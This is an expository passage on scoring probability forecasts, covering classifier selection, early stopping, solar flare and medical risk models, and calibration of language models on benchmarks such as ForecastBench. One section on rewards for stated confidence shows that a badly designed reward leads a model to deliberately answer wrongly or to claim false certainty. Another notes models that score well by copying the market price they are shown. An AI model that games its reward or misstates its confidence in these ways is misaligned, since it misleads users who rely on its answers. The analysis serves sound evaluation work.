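With 100 or 200 selection cases, choosing a classifier by log loss led to the smallest shortfall on every final measure, even accuracy. On average, choosing by either log loss or RMSE led to better choices than choosing by the final measure itself. The area under the ROC curve did as well as log loss with 500 cases, and RMSE did as well with 1,000. Accuracy, lift and the F score were less reliable.

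Accuracy on one set of cases is a poor guide to accuracy on new cases, possibly because it is a coarse measure. With 100 cases, changing one predicted label moves accuracy by a percentage point, and many models tie. Probability scores also use how far each forecast was from the outcome, so they get more information from each case. Skalak and colleagues offer two other possible explanations for the success of log loss, its link to maximum likelihood and its heavy penalty for large errors, but say they have no evidence for either yet.

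Log loss did well here but gave erratic results in Ferri and colleagues' study. These findings are compatible, because recalibration with a logistic curve keeps forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, which largely protected the models here from the extreme penalties for zero probabilities. The result could differ for models that often forecast exactly 0 or 1.

When Skalak and colleagues repeated the experiment without recalibration, models chosen by accuracy or ROC area were often so poorly calibrated that their log loss was worse than that of a constant forecast of the base rate in the training data. Choosing by log loss avoided these models, but it also excluded some that ranked the cases very well and needed only recalibration.

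Recalibration changed the ranking of classifiers in an earlier experiment. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, tested 2,000 models on each of seven problems. Before recalibration, neural networks and bagged decision trees, which average many trees, gave the best-calibrated probabilities. After it, support vector machines and boosted trees overtook them. As with forecasters D and A, it was better to start with a model that sorted the cases well and then recalibrate it.

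The choice of measure mattered less among the strongest models. Skalak and colleagues plotted 8,910 classifiers on pairs of measures, and the points often formed a funnel. Models near the top on one measure were usually near the top on the other, while weaker models varied much more.

### Calibration and refinement during training

Developers usually train a neural network over many passes, or epochs, through the same data. They save the network after each epoch and often keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this version can be a compromise between calibration and refinement, which reach their best values at different times during training.

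In their main example, a network learning to recognize pictures, the version with the lowest log loss had neither the best calibration nor the best refinement. With further training, such a network can keep getting better at separating the classes while becoming overconfident on new cases. The growing calibration error then hides the improvement in refinement.

Berta and colleagues therefore choose the epoch by refinement and correct calibration afterwards. Since refinement is the loss that remains after perfect recalibration, they estimate it by recalibrating the network after every epoch and measuring the loss again. They use temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number β. With two classes, it changes a forecast p to:

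p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

A β above 1 moves forecasts away from 0.5, and a β between 0 and 1 moves them towards 0.5, without changing the order of two-class forecasts. For forecaster D, a β of about 5.4 turns 0.6 into 0.9 and 0.4 into 0.1, which are C's forecasts. The method cannot correct B, because no positive β changes forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

The table gives average results on test pictures for two kinds of network, each trained ten times on three collections of pictures. Temperature scaling was applied to the final network in every case. The Brier scores are sums over all the classes.

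| Network and pictures | Log loss, chosen by log loss | Log loss, chosen by refinement | Brier score, chosen by log loss | Brier score, chosen by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 0.367 | 0.366 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
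| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.042 |

Choosing by refinement lowered the log loss by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR collections and hardly changed it on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. On CIFAR-10, it improved the Brier score by 7% to 8%, yet the ECE was 0.007 instead of 0.006 for both networks. That difference is within the margin of error, but ECE alone would have shown no benefit.

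Choosing an epoch by the Brier score, which picks the same epoch as RMSE, worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as choosing by refinement. On CIFAR-100, it gave a log loss no better than that of the usual method. Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score as an alternative for developers who do not want to recalibrate after every epoch, because it reacts less than log loss to sudden changes in calibration.

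They also tested boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on tabular data. Choosing by refinement helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show a clear advantage, and this method can overfit a small validation set. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling.

Refinement can also reach its best value before calibration does. In a mathematical model of logistic regression, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple. As the penalty weakened, calibration usually reached its best value first when most features were equally informative, while refinement usually did when only a few features were informative. In this model, treating the two separately cut log loss by up to 25%, far more than in the picture experiments.

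### Recent comparisons

Newer studies confirm that the agreement between measures varies with the models and the data. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) reports average rank correlations with the Brier score of 0.94 for ECE and 0.88 for log loss, much higher than Ferri and colleagues found. ECE also correlated strongly with accuracy (−0.83, negative because a lower ECE is better) but only weakly with the area under the ROC curve (−0.22).

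*Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) compared label and ranking measures with ECE, log loss and the Brier score for classifiers that predict which parts of a program contain faults. The two groups of measures were only moderately related, and many runs with high performance had large calibration errors.

One reason for a close link between ECE and accuracy appears in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, a study of language models that give a confidence for each answer. If a model has confidence q in every answer and is right in a share a of cases, then:

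- ECE = |a − q|
- Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose several models are always 90% confident and have accuracies between 60% and 80%. As accuracy rises, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. ECE, the Brier score and accuracy therefore all rank these models identically.

Yang and colleagues regard this as unfair to the less accurate models, because they all express the same confidence. They propose comparisons that equalize accuracy, for example by giving more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers. Rankings by ECE and the Brier score then often reversed.

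A ranking that reverses after reweighting may still have been correct. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 70% confident and right 60% of the time. Their ECEs are 0 and 0.10. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.30, so it appears worse than the second. Yet a user can rely on its stated confidence, because it is right 90% of the time on the original questions. The adjusted comparison is useful for studying how confident models are when they are wrong, but it no longer measures calibration on the original questions.

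A benchmark's main ranking may also leave out the quality of the probabilities. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, including recent models pretrained for tabular data. For two-class problems, they tuned and ranked the models by the area under the ROC curve. This measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the main ranking for these problems cannot identify the best-calibrated model. Even on the chosen measures, the ten models with the best average ranks did not differ significantly from one another.

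### What agreement between measures cannot settle

Two measures can agree because they share a fault. Ferri and colleagues found a rank correlation of 1.00 between absolute error and the average probability given to the correct class. The two agree perfectly because, for each case, the absolute errors over all the classes add up to twice the probability given to the incorrect classes. Both measures therefore reward overstated probabilities, and their agreement is not evidence that they pick the best probabilities.

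A stronger test compares a measure with a known true value. *V-ECE* (2026) ranks eight models on each dataset by estimated and by true calibration error. On problems with more than two classes, its own estimator had average rank correlations with the truth of about 0.8 for three versions of calibration error, while the other estimators reached at most 0.73. On 22 two-class datasets, two older estimators did better than the new one on one version, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.72 compared with 0.62. Estimates that are too high by a similar amount for every model can still rank the models correctly.

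Even a perfect estimate of calibration error would not show which forecasts to use. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models as forecasters, gives an example with bets at even odds. One forecaster always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is wrong in a small fraction ε of cases, so its Brier score is ε. Another gives 2/3 in three-quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 1/6.

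The first forecaster is much better by the Brier score. But a bettor who believes a forecast of 1 may stake everything, and will lose it all if the forecast is wrong. The calibrated forecasts are therefore safer for someone who considers total ruin infinitely bad, since any chance of ruin then outweighs any gain. If a bettor instead makes many small bets of a fixed size, the first forecaster's rare mistakes matter little and its forecasts are worth far more.

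## Forecasts scored in use: solar flares, medicine and language models

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but an analyst with a record of forecasts and outcomes can still compare forecasters on the same cases and check their calibration. The results depend on which cases are in the record, which matters most when forecasters answered different questions.

### Solar flares

Solar flares are outbursts on the sun that can disrupt communications on Earth. Each day, several agencies publish the probability that a flare above a certain strength will occur the next day. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared nine sets of these forecasts for 2016 and 2017. Because the records had gaps, they used only the 577 days on which all nine were available. Flares of class C1.0 or stronger occurred on 30.3% of those days.

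The table shows four of the nine, along with the scores of a constant forecast of 30.3%. The RMSE and skill scores follow from the published Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier score | RMSE | Brier skill score | Log loss | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (US weather and ocean agency) | 0.144 | 0.379 | 0.32 | 0.449 | 20.5% |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.415 | 0.19 | 0.515 | 26.3% |
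| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.429 | 0.13 | infinite | 27.3% |
| MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin) | 0.193 | 0.439 | 0.09 | 0.587 | 27.5% |
| Always 30.3% | 0.211 | 0.460 | 0 | 0.613 | 30.3% |

All four had a better Brier score than the constant forecast, though MCSTAT's was only 9% lower. ASSA came third on the Brier score but last on log loss, because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

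Three kinds of curve help to explain the ranking:

- The Murphy curves put NOAA ahead of ASSA at every threshold for acting, so anyone choosing between the two should use NOAA, whatever their costs.
- The reliability curves show that SIDC and MCSTAT forecast flares too often. When they gave a certain probability, flares usually occurred less often than that.
- The ROC curves, which ignore calibration, show that NOAA was best at separating flare days from quiet days and ASSA was worst.

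ASSA and MCSTAT thus have similar Brier scores for different reasons. Recalibration can fix only MCSTAT's fault, so a user who can recalibrate the forecasts might reasonably prefer MCSTAT, even though its Brier score is the highest of the four.

The scores disagreed more for flares ten times as strong, which occurred on about 15 of 431 days (3.5%). A Japanese forecast, NICT, gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, like forecaster B. It had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasts but an infinite log loss. Its Murphy curve was the lowest at most thresholds, though not at very high ones. Most of the 17 had a worse log loss than a constant forecast of 3.5%. With so few flare days, a few different outcomes could change these rankings.

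Dimitriadis and colleagues also give a real example of forecasts with lower error but worse calibration. They scored forecasts by a panel of professional economists of whether the US economy would shrink, over 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006. One quarter ahead, the panel's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.118, against 0.143 for one of its regular members. The average had a larger calibration term, 0.045 against 0.019, but also nearly twice the resolution, 0.104 against 0.053. Four quarters ahead, the average's resolution and calibration term were both 0.018, so its Brier score of 0.177 was no better than always forecasting the overall frequency of quarters in which the economy shrank.

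### When discrimination and calibration favour different medical models

Studies of medical models commonly report the area under the ROC curve. Zhu and colleagues note that calibration gets less attention, although doctors and patients use the predicted risk itself to decide on treatment. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the area under the curve and calibration, along with net benefit and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the event.

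Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which discrimination and calibration favour different models. They began with real data on 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men whose prostate cancer was being monitored without immediate treatment. The models predict whether the next biopsy will find high-grade cancer, so that men at low risk can skip it. Missing such a cancer is assumed to be seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so a man should skip the biopsy if his risk is below 1/8, or 12.5%.

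One model learned from the real biopsy results. For a second model, Zhu and colleagues simulated less accurate clinics, which gave the wrong result for 15% of men with high-grade cancer and 15% of men without it. They also gave this model an additional, simulated predictor that the first one lacked. They then tested both models on the real results of men whose data had not been used for training:

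| Measure | Model from accurate results | Model from inaccurate results, with extra predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Observed cancers / expected cancers | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.156 |
| Net benefit of skipping biopsies at 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.037 |

The extra predictor improved discrimination, but the inaccurate results made the forecasts too high. The Brier score slightly favoured the better-calibrated model, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. (Zhu and colleagues print half these Brier scores, because they define the score with a factor of one half.)

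The net benefit differs much more. Here, net benefit is the share of men correctly spared a biopsy, minus seven times the share whose cancer is missed. A value of 0.16 is equivalent to sparing 16 of every 100 men a biopsy without missing any cancers, and 0.037 is equivalent to sparing about four.

The errors in the training results explain this gap. If a man's true risk is r, his chance of a positive result at one of the inaccurate clinics is 0.85r + 0.15(1 − r), or 0.15 + 0.7r, which is never below 15%. A model that learned those results perfectly would therefore never put a man below the 12.5% threshold for biopsy, and everyone would have one. The fitted model did put some men below the threshold, but too few.

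A developer who knew the error rates could subtract 0.15 from each forecast and divide the result by 0.7. That would remove most of the bias and keep the better discrimination. If the forecasts must be used unchanged, the other model is the better choice.

### What the weighted Brier score changes

Few of these patients would use a threshold above 40%, so Zhu and colleagues replace the Brier score's equal weights with a function w(c), which describes how common each threshold c is among patients. For a predicted risk of p, the penalty is:

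- Event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c)w(c) dc
- Event does not happen: ∫ from 0 to p of c·w(c) dc

If w(c) is 1 everywhere, this is half the squared error. Zhu and colleagues tried three other weight functions, all beta distributions:

| Weight function | Most common threshold | Model from accurate results | Model from inaccurate results, with extra predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 12.5% | 0.088 | 0.096 |
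| Beta(3,15) | 12.5% | 0.084 | 0.095 |
| Beta(4,3) | 60% | 0.089 | 0.090 |

With the two weight functions that suit these patients, the second model's score is 9% and 13% worse than the first's, whereas with the ordinary Brier score it is less than 3% worse. The first model's advantage also becomes statistically clear. With Beta(4,3), which would suit patients who fear an unnecessary biopsy more than a missed cancer, the difference between the models' scores nearly disappears.

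The weights also distinguish between kinds of miscalibration. In a simulation with a million cases, one model overstated the risks above 50%, and another understated those below 50% by an equivalent amount. Both had a Brier score of 0.214. With weights concentrated on thresholds below 50%, the model that overstated high risks scored 0.108 and the one that understated low risks scored 0.123. The true risks scored 0.107, so errors about high risks hardly mattered for patients with such thresholds.

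The weights have to come from outside the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors patients with their predicted risks, asking whether they would treat each one, and working out the thresholds from the answers. The exact weighting curve seems to matter little, since Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) ranked the models in the same order.

### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model generates text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A user with access to these probabilities can turn those for "Yes" and "No" into a forecast for a yes-or-no question. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing 0.6 by their sum, 0.8, gives a forecast of 0.75 for yes.

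This method is harder to use for longer answers. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance of one exact wording, not the chance that the answer is correct. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but each has its own probability. A model may also assign a high probability to a common mistake.

The alternative is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number. This works with any model that can follow the instruction, and the benchmarks discussed below obtain probabilities this way. However, the number is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. Either kind of probability can be scored like any other forecast, whether it is the probability that the answer is correct or that something will happen.

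### Stated confidence on difficult questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) is a benchmark of difficult academic questions. The model gives each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the benchmark reports accuracy and root mean squared calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy in bins. At release, all the tested models had low accuracy and high calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for most models.

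Some of the error came from the exam itself. *HLE-Verified* (2026), published in February 2026, revised faulty questions and answers and tested models on both versions. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam, original | 40.4% | 56% | 96% |
| Whole exam, revised | 48.2% | 49% | 97% |
| Faulty questions, before revision | 19.0% | 74% | 93% |
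| Faulty questions, after revision | 48.9% | 45% | 94% |

Calibration error may have fallen as accuracy rose because Gemini 3 Pro nearly always gave a confidence of about 95%. If an overconfident model always states the same confidence, its accuracy and calibration error add up to that confidence. The sums in the last column barely change, which fits this explanation. If it is right, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error contains little information beyond its accuracy.

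Such confidence is a worse probability forecast than always stating 50%, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. On the revised exam, a calibration error of 0.49 contributes 0.24 to the Brier score. If every answer had the same confidence, refinement would add another 0.25, for a total of 0.49.

The exam also exaggerates overconfidence because it excludes questions that leading models could answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If only the 100 questions it got wrong go into an exam, its accuracy there will be 0% and its calibration error 90%. Models that weren't used to select the questions are less affected, but they may make some of the same mistakes.

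*Humanity's Last Exam* treats high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that either can occur without the other. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are false, and the highest possible calibration error if they are all right.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested question-answering systems from six AI labs. The models routinely gave a confidence of 90–100% but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in that range. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, which could let users tell safer answers from riskier ones. The analysis of confidence in wrong answers excluded fourteen that had no stated confidence.

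*TCSAlgBench* (2026), also from September, applies the exam's calibration measure to proofs in theoretical computer science. For each of 398 problems, the model outputs a confidence level while writing a proof, which a verifier then accepts or rejects. The bins hold about 40 proofs each, so chance alone can produce gaps of about 8 percentage points.

### Training a model to state honest confidence

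If developers reward a model only for correct answers, its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. They can change this by subtracting the squared error of the confidence. Let a be the chance that the answer is correct and q the stated confidence. With one point for a correct answer, the expected reward is:

a − [(q − a)² + a(1 − a)] = a² − (q − a)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to a, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then a², which increases with a, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

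The reward for correctness is essential, as a comparison of four rewards shows. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct, but it could also give an answer that is certainly wrong:

| Reward | Best answer, 60% confidence | Best answer, 100% confidence | Wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Minus squared error only | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
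| Correctness minus squared error | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness minus absolute error | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |

A language model trained only to minimize squared error does best by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Subtracting absolute error from its reward would teach it to claim certainty.

Training may not fully produce the behaviour that has the highest expected reward under the formula. A model can also learn to state its confidence honestly on training questions and still be overconfident on harder or unfamiliar ones.

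### How easier questions lower a Brier score

In some tests, language models forecast real events, and the choice of questions can affect their scores as much as skill does. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* imagines a rival to the forecasting website Metaculus. Metaculus had asked whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, and the rival asks whether it will do so before 2020. The answer to the second question was much more certain, so equally skilled forecasters would get a better score on the rival site.

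Of the two parts of the expected Brier score, only the squared distance from the true probability depends on skill:

| True probability | Perfect forecast | Forecast off by 0.1 | Forecast off by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.088 |

Someone who forecasts 25% for events with a 5% chance gets a far better score than someone who correctly forecasts 30% for events with a 30% chance. A website could also improve its average score without changing how it forecasts. If it adds 100 questions with a true probability of 1% to 100 questions with a true probability of 30%, a perfect forecaster's expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.11.

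A low score therefore depends partly on how predictable the questions are. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.085. Even someone who knew the true probabilities could expect this score only if the questions were, on average, as predictable as events with a 9.4% or 90.6% chance.

The article suggests comparing the actual score with the score the forecaster should expect if all their forecasts were true probabilities. This is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. For the four forecasters in the 100 cases:

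| Forecaster | Actual Brier score | Score expected from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The differences are the same as in the earlier check of the MAE against twice the Brier score, with B overconfident and D too cautious. The comparison accounts for question difficulty, since easy questions lower both scores. But Metaculus Journal warns that the comparison cannot replace a proper score, because anyone can make the two scores match by always forecasting 50%, as A does.

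### Correcting for difficulty in ForecastBench

Forecasting tests also have to use questions whose answers are not available to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says the ideal method is to ask about future events and score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting and prediction-market websites, and software generates the other half from data such as economic series and conflict records.

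The benchmark compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and newer models have answered different questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark therefore adjusts each Brier score for difficulty:

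- For market questions, it uses the Brier score of the market price as the measure of difficulty.
- For questions generated from data, it fits a model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together, from the scores of everyone who answered.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the calculation for market questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions whose outcomes were known by August 2026. The market price's score on the same questions was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score over all questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596.

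Since March 2026, the benchmark has reported the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It is 100% × (1 − RMSE), so higher is better, and always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%. The adjusted score of 0.0596 becomes an index of 75.6%.

These are the main published comparisons:

| Date | Questions and measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
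|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All, adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2026 | All, adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI and Grok 4.20 preview) |
| April 2026 | Market, Brier Index | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| August 2026 | Market, Brier Index | 75.6% | 76.6% (Cassi AI) |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On questions generated from data, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

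These systems may search for information or combine several models, so the results do not measure a single language model working alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautions that the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already raised this objection in April 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. In October 2025, for example, GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two were compared only through other models that shared questions with each.

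### What the correction can and cannot fix

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by almost five points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the market's average score over all questions, which rose by 37% as more outcomes became known. The adjusted score stayed at −0.0173 throughout. Indexes from April and August are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

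Subtracting the market's score also slightly overcorrects for question difficulty. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.03 from one question to another, the average forecaster's score rises by only about 0.02, so subtracting the full 0.03 helps forecasters who happened to get harder questions. The superforecasters' mix of questions was balanced, so correcting for this only changes their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

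Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the Brier Index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. Because the index takes a square root, it rewards exaggeration on a single question, as the RMSE does. With ten independent questions, the best forecast is already very close to the true probability, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

Taking the square root also changed the predicted date at which language models would match superforecasters. Extending a straight line through past Brier scores gave March 2027, while doing the same with the Brier Index gave May 2027. The dates differ because progress that is steady on one scale is not steady on the other. The best systems probably reached parity well before either date.

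### Comparing forecasters with the market price

ForecastBench shows most forecasters the market price when it asks a market question, so a model can get a good score by copying the price. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast matched the price exactly.

Dominus calculates that copying the price every time would have given a Brier Index of 70.9% in August 2026. ForecastBench's baseline models had a median of 68.1% when they could see the price, which is worse than copying it, and 51.5% when they could not, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored about 4.7 points higher than copying would have.

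Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, with adjusted scores of −0.0220 and −0.0173, and each was significantly better than the market when tested alone. The adjusted scores use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown about ten days earlier. The later price was harder to beat, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying the price they were shown.

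These results are consistent with parity between AI systems and superforecasters. Two forecasters can be equally accurate whether or not either improves much on the market price. Someone who already has the price should care most about how much a forecast improves on it. The published index does not show that improvement separately.

### When everyone answers the same questions

Scores need no correction for difficulty if all forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus runs such a contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the summer 2026 contest were still professionals,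 but their ranks give little information about the size of their lead.

The choice of bots mattered more than the final gap between the teams. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, so results for "AI forecasters" depend heavily on whether they are for the best systems or the average one.

Comparing forecasters on only a few questions can mislead, even when the questions are identical. On 4 November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with prices from the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, but the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican won. The result in Alaska could therefore change each score by more than the 0.015 difference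 between the first two.

Most of that gap, about 0.012, came from four races that the Democrats won: Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. The superforecasters had given the Democrat a higher probability than Polymarket had in all four. Election results in different states tend to move together, so if one party does better nationally than the market expected, the same forecaster could benefit in all four races. The 16 races are therefore weaker evidence than 16 independent events would be.

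The superforecasters also scored 0.086 on ForecastBench in March 2026. The match is a coincidence, because the questions were different and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty.

Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are harder to test. If the condition never happens, nobody can score the forecast, and if it does, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.
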